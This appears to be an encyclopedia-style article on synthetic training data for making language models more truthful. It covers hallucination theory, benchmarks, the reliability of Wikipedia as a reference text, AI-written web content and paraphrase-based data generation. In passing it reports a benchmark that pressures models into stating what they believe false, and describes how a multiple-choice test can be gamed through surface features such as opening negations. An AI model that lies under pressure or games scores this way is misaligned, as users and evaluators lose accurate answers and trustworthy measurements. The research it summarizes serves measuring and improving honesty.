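# Synthetic training data for improving truthfulness in language models

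## What truthfulness is and why training data is made for it

Synthetic training data for truthfulness is text that one language model writes to train another to say more true things and fewer false ones. The first model works from documents that the developers trust, such as encyclopedia articles, textbooks or technical standards. It turns them into questions with answers, explanations, dialogues and other training examples, sometimes a hundred or more per passage. Developers make this data because ordinary training rewards likely text, which can be false.

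### From next words to answers

A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) During *pretraining*, developers run it over a very large collection of documents, many of them from the web. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next word more probable. To write, the model picks a word from its predictions, adds it to the text and repeats. Anything it states without looking it up comes from the weights. *Closed-book questions* test what the model can answer from its weights alone, without documents or a search engine.

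A model that has only been pretrained, called a *base model*, continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore add later stages of training. In *fine-tuning*, they train the model more briefly on chosen examples, often questions with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes answers, people or another program score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In *continued pretraining*, developers train an existing model to predict the next word in new documents, such as a library of telecommunications standards. They can use synthetic examples in any of these stages, and *It's All Training* (2026) describes models that learn from generated text alone, in a single stage.

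### Truthful, honest, calibrated, faithful

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, gave definitions that fit in three lines:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

"Belief" is shorthand for a claim that a model consistently asserts, uses in reasoning and defends; it implies no view about minds. A system that is honest (it states only what it believes) and undeluded (its beliefs are true) must be truthful. A system that never states anything also counts as truthful, which complicates scoring.

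If every document a model learned from gave the wrong year for a battle, the model would honestly state that year and be wrong. MASK, a benchmark of more than 1,500 examples, tests for the opposite failure. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), it first elicits what a model takes to be true and then pressures it to say otherwise, for instance by giving it a half-finished draft full of falsehoods to continue. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

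Evans and colleagues chose truthfulness as their standard partly because anyone can check a statement against the world without first working out what a model believes. They also saw a problem with using honesty as the standard. If training rewards a falsehood and punishes dishonesty, a model can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. The same problem applies to synthetic data, which mainly changes what a model believes, so bad examples could leave a model as honest as before but less truthful.

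*Calibration* means that probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Even a well-calibrated model can *hallucinate*, which means presenting a false or unsupported statement as fact. If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, the model spreads its probability over all the dates, and if it then picks one and states it, the statement is almost certainly false. Kalai and Vempala (2023) turned this observation into a theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

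*Faithfulness* is agreement with a supplied document. A model that faithfully summarizes an astronomy textbook from 1990 will report nine planets, although astronomers now recognize eight. Google's FACTS benchmarks score faithfulness and closed-book knowledge separately, and models with similar scores on one can differ on the other. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same on faithfulness (69.6% and 69.0%) but about 20 points apart on closed-book knowledge (55.8% and 76.4%).

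### Why likely text is often false

The best-known demonstration is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and finance. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 tested replied "You smash a mirror", which is true but unhelpful. The largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

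Lin and colleagues called such answers imitative falsehoods. People often write them, so a model that predicts human text well will give them a high probability, and a better predictor should produce more of them. Consistent with this, the largest models were generally the least truthful. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, against 94% for a person with internet access. However, Lin and colleagues made the questions hard on purpose. They discarded candidates that GPT-3 consistently got right, which left 437, and then used what they had learned to write 380 more. The 58% is therefore a poor guide to how truthful the model is in everyday use. Two outside checkers also disagreed with 6–7% of the reference answers.

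Larger models no longer do worse on TruthfulQA. In January 2025, a post by the benchmark's makers, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, reported that the top scorers were now often the most capable models generally, and that even base models seemed to improve with size. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that much of the reduction in misconceptions comes from the later training stages.

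The benchmark's multiple-choice form, which many developers use, can also be gamed. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the original version with the question hidden. The benchmark's makers responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one, but this helped less than they hoped. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, gave a basic statistical classifier six surface features of each answer, such as its length, its hedging and the number of negations. Without the question, the classifier separated true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time. They also cite a small language model that reached 83% from the answer choices alone. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

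This is a concern for anyone who makes training data, because examples that correct misconceptions tend to begin with "No", and a model could raise its score by learning that habit without learning any facts. Namjoo and colleagues have released a cleaned set of 476 of the 790 pairs, on which their classifier's accuracy falls to about chance.

Misconceptions are only part of the trouble, because most false statements about obscure people and places imitate nobody. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain these through an easier task. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and sort them. Any language model can serve as the sorter: call a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

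error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements and δ measures miscalibration. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates, so the |V|/|E| term is tiny, and next-word training pushes δ towards zero. What is left over is that a base model which cannot tell true from false on some class of facts will write falsehoods about them.

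For facts with no pattern behind them, like birthdays, the bound is simpler. A base model's error rate should be at least about the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once so far.

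The theorem assumes error-free training text, so clean reference documents alone are not enough to prevent hallucination. Restating a rare fact a hundred times takes it out of the group of facts seen only once. This is one way to understand why generated examples might help, but the proof assumes independent samples, and a hundred paraphrases of one passage are hardly independent. The theorem also does not imply that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers, joined to a calculator and programmed to reply "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though it would be a poor model of human text.

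Language models can store rare facts and still fail to recall them. A survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), describes models giving fluent false answers about such facts when they should admit doubt. The usual explanation was that the model had never learned the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it after reading the original text that led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions (who played first at this club, and where did this band first play). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning. The gap between popular and rare facts was a few percentage points for storage and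 often more than 25 for recall.

The strongest models, then, have learned many rare facts that they have trouble recalling. Wikipedia is a favorable case because developers often choose it as training text, and models may be much less likely to have learned a date that appears in one local obituary. Still, the result is a reason to generate examples even from documents that a model has already read, because restating a fact in new wordings and in both directions gives the model practice at recalling it.

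The third cause is how people grade models. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can only help. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they looked at grade this way. Training a model to do well on these benchmarks teaches it to guess when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 from answering and should abstain. With *t* = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and the same model should answer.

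### The proposal to change the text

If a model learns mistakes by imitating the web, one response is to give it better text to imitate. In 2021, Evans and colleagues proposed creating new texts and filtering old ones to make the training set more accurate and more explanatory, giving more weight to textbooks and academic papers, and adding notes on whether passages are true. They also warned that filtering the web for accuracy may get harder as AI systems come to write most of it.

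In later methods, language models write the new texts. Developers pick a *reference text*, a document they treat as correct. A *generating model* uses a passage from it to write *synthetic examples*, which are *grounded* if they contain only claims the passage supports. A checking step, often done by another model, compares the examples with the passage and discards those that fail. Developers then train a model, called the *trained model*, on the remaining examples, some of which may show how to decline a question. Actual pipelines skip or merge some of these steps, especially checking.

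### Measuring the result

To score a long answer, an evaluator splits it into *atomic claims*, short statements of one fact each, and compares every claim with a reference text. Let S be the number of claims that the text supports, C the number it contradicts and I the number it leaves undecided. *It's All Training* reports two scores:

- factual precision, S/(S + C)
- a stricter score, S/(S + C + I)

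Suppose a model writes 20 claims about a physicist, and the physicist's encyclopedia article supports 12, contradicts 3 and doesn't address 5. Precision leaves out the 5 undecided claims, which gives 12/15, or 80%. The stricter score counts them as wrong, which gives 12/20, or 60%. Any of the undecided claims may be true, so if the article and the labels are right, the share of true claims is between 60% and 85%. The 80% is a fair estimate only if the undecided claims are true about as often as the others, which is doubtful because invented details are often the kind that no article mentions. The stricter score can be too low because it counts true claims as wrong when the article omits them.

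Neither score counts the questions a model declines to answer. *FActScore* (2023), which introduced this way of scoring, computes the share of supported claims only over the questions a model responds to, and it warns that frequent abstention can raise the result. For example, in the same test with ten physicists, one model might write about all ten, with 12 claims supported, 3 contradicted and 5 undecided each time, and score 80% and 60%. Another might write about only the two most famous, with 38 claims supported and 2 undecided in total, and score 100% and 95%. The second model scores higher but supplies 38 supported facts, compared with 120 from the first. Which is preferable depends on the use, but the percentages alone don't show this tradeoff, so the share of questions declined has to be reported with them.

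Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports results on a closed-book test of 1,000 short factual questions. Given only the question, without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding an instruction that there is no penalty for being wrong and that a guess is more useful than "I don't know". Refusals fell from an average of 15% to under 1%. The instruction is sensible for comparing how much models can recall, but the score no longer reflects whether a model declines to answer when it should.

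### Where leading models stand

Closed-book accuracy has risen quickly. On SimpleQA Verified, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller view because it counts wrong answers and refusals separately. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains. The net score runs from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise it, wrong ones lower it and refusals leave it unchanged, so 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind it, found that frontier models scored only slightly above 0. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy, which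 lowered most models' scores, so the comparison, if anything, understates the change.

The same page ranks models by hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model judging by its name, is third at 8%, which shows that a model can do well on this measure by being ready to decline questions. By contrast, if Claude Fable 5.2's net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 12% of questions wrongly and left about 9% unanswered or partly answered. That would put its hallucination rate above 50%.

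## Choosing reference texts and judging their reliability

A synthetic example that closely follows its reference passage will repeat any mistake in the passage. Checking the example against the same passage won't reveal the mistake, and if the developer makes a hundred examples from each passage, all hundred may contain the mistake. The choice of reference texts therefore limits how truthful the training data can be.

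### What a developer needs from a reference text

Reference texts should above all be accurate, but they should also cover a broad range of subjects. The models in *It's All Training* learned from text generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. They lagged well behind on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, which *It's All Training* attributes to the limited set of sources.

Training examples are easier to generate from texts that make clear claims. A model can turn "the bridge opened in 1932" into dozens of questions, but a page arguing about why the city built the bridge contains few statements that are simply true or false. Knowing a text's date also matters because many facts change. The developer can then begin an example with "As of November 2024" so that it stays true.

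Finally, the developer needs permission to use the texts. Copyright covers most web pages, which has led to removals from public datasets and confusion over licenses. Some site owners now try to keep their pages out of training data.

The main kinds of reference text compare roughly like this:

| Reference text | Accuracy | Coverage | Clear claims | Known date | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
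| Encyclopedias | Good on average, uneven between articles | Very broad, not deep | Yes | Yes for Wikipedia, which dates every edit | Free license for Wikipedia, copyright for most others |
| Textbooks | High when published | Deep in established subjects | Yes, but often spread over a chapter | Year of the edition | Mostly copyright, some free |
| Medical guidelines | High, written by expert panels | Narrow | Yes, often with the strength of the evidence | Yes, and new versions replace old ones | Depends on the issuing body |
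| Technical standards | They define what is correct | Narrow | Very precise, with many cross-references | Version number | Some free, many sold |
| News | Mixed, with corrections later | Recent events | Mixed with quotation and opinion | Exact day | Mostly copyright |
| Structured databases | Varies by entry | Broad, but only facts that fit a field | One fact per entry | Sometimes | Often free |

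Developers have tried all of these. *It's All Training* adds 3,727 pages from Wikibooks, a free textbook collection, though mostly for cooking and other practical knowledge. It also reports a specialized model for telecommunications, a field that relies on technical standards. The Meditron project at the Swiss university EPFL trained medical models on tens of thousands of clinical guidelines, along with research papers. Google's KELM project used a model to turn entries from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, into millions of sentences. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) used news agencies to check claims rather than to generate text.

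Newspapers often correct an article days later in a separate item, so a developer who collects the article without the correction trains on the error. These corrections are common enough that *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) uses them to classify the mistakes that survive professional proofreading.

Most published work uses Wikipedia, probably because no other source in the table combines such breadth with short factual sentences and a license that lets anyone reuse the text. Companies can also pay for an interface that makes bulk reuse easier. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) describes this arrangement and argues that free knowledge also needs fair conditions.

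### Wikipedia's rules on sources

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so its reliability depends on rules about sources and on volunteers who enforce them. According to Information Age, the main rules are that articles must be objective, rely on reliable and verifiable third-party sources, and contain no original research. *Verifiability* means that a reader who follows a citation should find the claim in the cited source. Wiki Education, which brings university classes and other newcomers to Wikipedia, calls verifiability a core policy in *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026).

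Since 2018, volunteers on the English edition have also kept a list of publications that editors repeatedly argue about. Through public discussion, they rate each one as generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable, deprecated (editors should normally avoid it) or blacklisted (the software blocks links to it). The ratings are a starting point, and editors must still judge whether a well-rated newspaper is a good source for a particular claim. They may sometimes cite a badly rated one, for example for what it says about itself.

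Many Wikipedia articles fall short of these rules. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (Sáez Trumper, 2026) reports that more than 550,000 English articles, about one in thirteen, had at least one "citation needed" tag in September 2025. This count leaves out articles with missing citations that nobody had tagged.

A citation may also fail to support the sentence it follows. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) split 1,485 biographies into short claims and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge the support for each. In an initial check on 160 claims, the model agreed with three human judges about as well as they agreed with one another, which was only moderately. Of the claims in the articles' opening sections, 19.3% had no support in the rest of the article. Of the claims citing an openly readable source, 26.5% had no support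 in that source.

An unsupported claim can still be true. Many of the opening claims were dates and places of birth, which an article often gives only once, and some of the cited claims may rest on a book that the researchers couldn't open. Openings are popular as training material, and *It's All Training* takes only the opening section from about 40,000 of its articles. This gives a developer the most important facts about each subject but often omits the evidence for them.

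### How accurate Wikipedia is

In the best-known study, from 2005, the journal *Nature* sent specialists pairs of articles on scientific subjects, one from Wikipedia and one from Encyclopaedia Britannica, without telling them which was which. *How bad (or good) is Wikipedia?* (Smallbones and Kolbe, 2025) reports that the specialists found 162 errors in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica across 42 pairs, or 3.9 errors per article against 2.9. Wikipedia therefore had about a third more errors, though people still cite the result as proof that the two are about equally good. A developer can also infer little about the millions of articles in a current download from 42 science articles that are two decades old.

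In July 2025 the German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung* published a much larger test of the German edition, which Smallbones and Kolbe describe in detail. Its reporters drew more than 1,000 articles at random. An AI system flagged suspicious statements, and the newspaper's archivists checked them. The newspaper counted an article as faulty only if two people were convinced that something in it was wrong. More than a third of the articles met that standard. At least 20% contained outdated information, and almost as many contained information that had never been correct.

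Some false alarms remained even after the double check. The newspaper had faulted an article about a Scottish road, the A99, over where it said the road ends, but later admitted that the article was right. It had also flagged a discrepancy in the birth year of the politician Angelica Balabanoff, but according to a 2016 biography, she gave several different birth dates and claimed to be younger than she was. The archivists checked only what the AI system had flagged, so the count leaves out any errors the system missed.

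Random Wikipedia articles are often neglected. In *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Bayer (2025) instead tested featured articles, the roughly 0.1% of the English edition that have passed a volunteer review for accuracy, neutrality, completeness and style. Each day for 31 days, Bayer, who has made more than 50,000 edits to Wikipedia, asked ChatGPT 5 to find at least one error in the featured article on the main page, then checked each answer against the sources. Bayer accepted at least one error as real in 28 of the 31 articles.

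A few of these were pedantic, as Bayer says, and ChatGPT was wrong fairly often too. But some of the mistakes in the articles are instructive for anyone who generates training data. One article stated that a Croatian peninsula had no roads until 1946. The cited source said that it had no roads *for vehicular traffic*, and mentioned primitive roads for pack animals from the early 1800s. An editor had made the sentence false by shortening it. Another claim was that *People* magazine had ranked the actor Chris Pratt second on its 2014 list of sexiest men. The cited HuffPost article supported this, but the magazine apparently never ranked anyone second, and a sourcing rule can't catch an error in the source.

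For synthetic data, the share of faulty facts is more useful to know than the share of faulty articles. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring it in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. They drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia and had an AI system search the rest of it for passages that contradicted them. People confirmed 23 of the 44 contradictions the system proposed, which is 3.3% of the 700 facts (±1.7 percentage points).

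Semnani and colleagues present 3.3% as a minimum for the rate of contradictions, because their search will have missed some. The true error rate could be higher or lower. When two passages conflict, at least one is wrong, but it may be the other passage and not the fact in the sample. The method also cannot find the many errors that contradict nothing else in Wikipedia.

These results are closer than they look, because a source can get 97% of its facts right and still have an error in nearly every long article. If 3% of facts are wrong and the errors fall at random, an article with 20 facts has a 46% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.97²⁰), and an article with 100 facts has a 95% chance.

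The errors also tend to be small. In a larger collection of 331 contradictions, Semnani and colleagues found that 54.7% involved conflicting numbers. In 42% of those cases, the numbers, often years, differed by exactly one. Such an error looks plausible, so a generating model will copy it into every example.

Quality varies by subject. History had the highest rate of contradictions in Semnani and colleagues' sample, followed by everyday life and by society and the social sciences, while mathematics and technology had much lower rates. Quality varies even more by language, because volunteers write each Wikipedia edition independently. *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (Cappa, Kong and colleagues, 2025) studies the resulting disagreements. For example, ice melted on the southern peak of the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise, which made the northern peak the higher one. The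 newspaper's test found that the English edition had noted the change but the German one hadn't.

Simple programs wrote much of some Wikipedia editions by filling in templates from databases. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) reports that such articles make up more than half of the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and that one user has added over a million, of disputed quality, to the Egyptian Arabic edition. Accuracy figures for English are therefore a poor guide to these editions, and a large number of articles doesn't mean a developer can learn much from one.

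### Old copies and deliberate changes

Developers usually work from a *snapshot*, a copy of the whole site on one day. Semnani and colleagues, for example, used the one from November 1, 2024. Using a fixed text makes a project reproducible, but editors keep changing the original, at about six edits a second according to Sáez Trumper, and the snapshot still contains every error they fix afterwards. Bayer alone corrected 35 errors during the experiment in late 2025, and any that were already there on November 1, 2024 remain in the snapshot Semnani and colleagues used.

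The snapshot also keeps facts that were true when it was taken but no longer are. Its date is a limited guide to how current its facts are, because a snapshot from 2024 contains many sentences that nobody has edited since 2009. The German article's figure for the number of Levi's shops was that old. Wikipedia has a notice for outdated pages, but the German edition displayed it on only about 8,000 of them, while the newspaper's sample suggests that more than 600,000 needed it, so filtering out pages with the notice would hardly help. It would help to date each claim by when an editor last checked it, but Wikipedia doesn't record this.

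One remedy for outdated reference texts is to add newer documents. *It's All Training* includes 130 extra documents, some about events after its snapshot. The old statement stays in the data, though. If the developer generates a hundred examples from the old article and ten from the new document, the model trains on the outdated version far more often.

Articles may become more outdated, because the German edition has about half as many volunteers as in 2008 and about four times as many articles. Editors tend to improve an article quickly when the public suddenly takes an interest in it, but the newspaper found that almost 90% of page views go to the 99% of articles that don't get such attention.

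People sometimes add false statements to a source on purpose. Most vandalism on Wikipedia is crude and disappears quickly, but some can last for years. In 2020 someone changed the number of floors given for 70 Pine Street, a New York skyscraper, in what looks like vandalism. The wrong number was still there in October 2025, when the featured article appeared on the main page, even though the article's first lines gave the right number.

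A natural defense against vandalism is to keep only text that has survived for some weeks or months. This removes crude vandalism but would have missed the skyscraper example. Checking the article for internal contradictions would have worked better in that case, and a language model can do this with little compute.

Paid editing is harder to detect. *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* (Pacifici, 2026) reports on an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. A professional can add true, well-cited sentences and remove unwelcome ones, and checking the remaining claims one by one would find nothing wrong.

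### Text that a model wrote

Reference texts now include writing by language models. If a model invents a detail, someone pastes it into an encyclopedia, and a developer uses that page as a reference text, then a training example that repeats the invented detail counts as grounded.

The problem is widespread on the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the known error rates of two detectors. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited, and the share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year. On the web's most central sites, the share was 11.6%. Those sites include Wikipedia's parent organization, Wikimedia, but also blogging and website-building platforms, so the figure isn't an estimate for Wikipedia.

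Switching to other kinds of reference text only partly helps. Visokay and colleagues found much less AI text on government and university sites than on commercial ones. They also cite an audit of 186,000 articles from American newspapers in the summer of 2025. It detected AI use in about 9% of them, mostly in small local papers.

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) gives an early measurement of AI-generated content in new Wikipedia articles. It used two detectors, each set to wrongly flag 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5. The detectors flagged over 5% of newly created English articles and a smaller share of new German, French and Italian ones.

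Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (January 2026) examines 178 articles that an AI-text detector flagged among the 3,078 new ones written by participants in the organization's programs since 2022. None of the flagged articles dated from before ChatGPT. About half the staff spent a month checking them against their sources. They expected made-up references but found them in only 7% of the articles. More than two-thirds failed verification for a reason that is harder to notice, which is that they cited real, relevant sources that didn't contain the claims. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

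The authors were newcomers, many of them students, so the rate of AI use may not hold for other editors. But the finding about citations matters more widely. Walden and colleagues, using a different method, found no support for about a quarter of cited claims in ordinary biographies, which is far less than "nearly every sentence". The finding also means that a filter that keeps articles with many good references would let this material through.

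English Wikipedia tightened its rules on AI-generated content in March 2026. Adair (2026) explains in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that the earlier guideline had only barred people from generating new articles from scratch. The new one, which 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* dates to March 20, bars them from using language models to generate or rewrite any article content, with two exceptions. Editors may use a model for translation, and they may let one suggest small improvements to their own prose if a person reviews the suggestions and the model adds nothing of its own. German Wikipedia had adopted a ban in February, also with an exception for machine translation, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

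Enforcing the ban depends on someone noticing AI text. After Wiki Education began sending automatic warnings in the fall of 2025, the share of its students' writing flagged as AI-generated fell to just above 10%. Most of the flagged text was in drafts and exercises rather than live articles. Its staff have no good way to tell how much AI text the detector misses. The ban also does nothing by itself about text from before March 2026.

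A developer could avoid nearly all of this material by using a snapshot from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the reference would then be four years out of date. That may be acceptable for medieval history but plainly isn't for medicine or sport, so it makes sense to choose the snapshot by subject.

### When the answer key comes from the same encyclopedia

Testing often can't expose these faults, because the test uses the same source as the training data. If Wikipedia supplies both the training data and the answer key, a model that repeats one of Wikipedia's errors is marked correct.

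Suppose a test covers 100 facts and is graded against an encyclopedia that gets 3 of them wrong. A model that learned all 100 from the encyclopedia, errors included, scores 100%, while a model that learned the truth about all 100 from elsewhere scores 97%. Their true accuracies are 97% and 100%, respectively. Real models won't differ this neatly, but such a test can't be trusted for differences of a few percentage points, and many reported gains are that small.

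Newman and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, compared several ways of making fine-tuning data about people, plots and medical terms. Their reference texts, which they call gold documents, came from Wikipedia. They assumed that every claim in a gold document was correct, so they didn't filter those claims. They also assumed that the document contained everything relevant about its subject, so they counted a claim as wrong if the document didn't support it. They relied on both assumptions again in the test, where the same checking model graded the answers against Wikipedia articles.

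The test subjects were different from the training subjects, so no model could score well just by memorizing the articles it had trained on. This makes the evaluation less circular than in some other work. Newman and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a model may make true claims that aren't in Wikipedia, and that their checker sometimes rejects claims the article supports, but they don't discuss what happens when the article is wrong.

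Independent evidence suggests that Wikipedia contradicts itself often enough to matter. Semnani and colleagues examined two widely used test sets built from it. In AmbigQA, a set of questions, 4.0% of the answers contradicted something else in the same copy of Wikipedia. In FEVEROUS, a set of claims for fact-checking systems, 7.3% of the claims labeled as supported did. One such claim said that the French duchy of Châtellerault was created in 1515, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia dated the title 23 years earlier. Whether a system got the claim "right" therefore depended on which page it found first.

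A second source can reveal errors that the model copied from the encyclopedia and whether claims that the encyclopedia doesn't address are true. The unaddressed claims are by far the larger group in Saeed and Razniewski's results. They had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, then split articles into claims and compared these with Wikipedia. For subjects that Wikipedia covers, it supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecided. Factual precision, which ignores the undecided claims, would be about 98%.

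Wikipedia had no article on 43% of the subjects. For these, Saeed and Razniewski searched a list of 133 other sites, including encyclopedias, government sites, academic publishers and news agencies. Where they found usable evidence, it supported 57.6% of the claims. A test that relied only on Wikipedia would have skipped these articles, where the model's claims were supported least often.

A second source can change a score. In the earlier example of 20 claims about a physicist, the encyclopedia supported 12 and left 5 undecided. Suppose a good biography confirms 2 of the undecided claims, refutes the other 3, and shows that 1 of the 12 supported claims repeats a mistake in the encyclopedia. Then 12 − 1 + 2 = 13 of the 20 claims are true, or 65%, compared with a factual precision of 80%. The copied mistake is the most useful discovery for the developer, because it points to a passage that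 needs fixing before anyone generates more examples from it.

The second source has to be independent of the first, which is becoming harder to arrange. Many websites copy Wikipedia, so Saeed and Razniewski blocked Wikipedia and its mirrors from the search. They also searched by the subject's name alone, so that the model's article couldn't influence which evidence came up. These steps remove direct copies, but not a news story whose author looked up a date on Wikipedia, or a page written by a language model that was trained on it. For facts that matter, such as drug doses, the safest second source predates the first or draws on original records.

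## Turning one passage into many training examples

Training a model on many different restatements of a reference text works much better than training it on the text itself, even several times over. A model trained only on the original can learn to reproduce it word for word and still fail simple questions about it. Methods for generating training examples differ mainly in how they vary the restatements.

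### Why rereading is not enough

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) used invented people to study the problem, because a model trained on the web may already have seen the test questions about a real person. They gave each of 100,000 people a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work, and used templates to write six-sentence biographies. They trained small language models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and asked them the same kinds of questions about the other half.

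When each person had a single biography, the model could continue the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the new questions correctly. A larger model trained on every biography 1,350 times also failed. More than half of the right answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name.

Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the biographies without changing the facts. Five versions in new wording, with the sentences in the same order, raised the score to 41%. Five versions in the original wording, with the sentences shuffled, raised it to 70%. Five versions with both changes raised it to 96.6%.

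To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to read the facts off the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the employer classifier was right only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name. The model had learned something like "the person born on this date, in this city, who went to this university, worked at Meta". A question supplies only the person's name, which wasn't enough for the model to recall the employer. When the model had trained on varied and shuffled biographies, the classifiers could identify all six facts almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them. If the sentence order changes between versions, the name is the only reliable clue to the facts, so the model learns to associate the facts with the name.

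A developer may not need to vary every passage. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, accuracy on people who still had only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The added text had to resemble the biographies, and general English text did not have this effect. Including questions from the start also helped. A model trained on the single biographies together with questions about half of the people correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the others.

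Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed similar models through training and tested them on unseen wordings. A model first learned which answers were common overall. Its score then reached a long plateau before it began to learn facts about individuals, and the plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During the plateau, the model was learning to attend to the name when predicting a fact. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already learned this, the plateau disappeared. The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, which may partly explain why well-covered people help the model learn about the rest.

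These models are tiny and were trained almost entirely on templates, so their exact scores are weak evidence about a model trained on the web, which has already learned to connect facts with names. But Calderon and colleagues found that much larger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, also fail to recall some facts they have stored.

### Four methods applied to one passage

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, compared several ways of generating variety. (They are a different team from the one behind TruthfulQA.) To see how the methods differ, take this invented passage as the reference text:

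> The Skerrow lighthouse opened in 1874. Its designer, Ada Renwick, had earlier planned the harbor at Port Lorne. The lamp burned oil until 1931, when the keepers switched to electricity.

**Paraphrase.** The generating model is prompted to rewrite the passage in its own words, covering every name, date and place and adding nothing. One result might be: "Ada Renwick, who had already planned Port Lorne's harbor, designed the lighthouse at Skerrow. It began operating in 1874, and its keepers replaced the oil lamp with an electric one in 1931." Each run gives a slightly different version, but the versions become repetitive after a few dozen runs.

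**Synthetic questions.** The generating model lists every question that the passage answers, with a short answer to each. Examples are "Who designed the Skerrow lighthouse? Ada Renwick" and, in the other direction, "Which lighthouse did Ada Renwick design? The Skerrow lighthouse". Every question must name its subject, because "Who designed it?" is unclear without the passage. *EVE* (2026), which describes a language model for Earth observation, uses a separate prompt to rewrite questions about a document so that they make sense without it. Generated documents also need this kind of context. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy fell when the training text didn't identify its source, such as the company a financial report was about.

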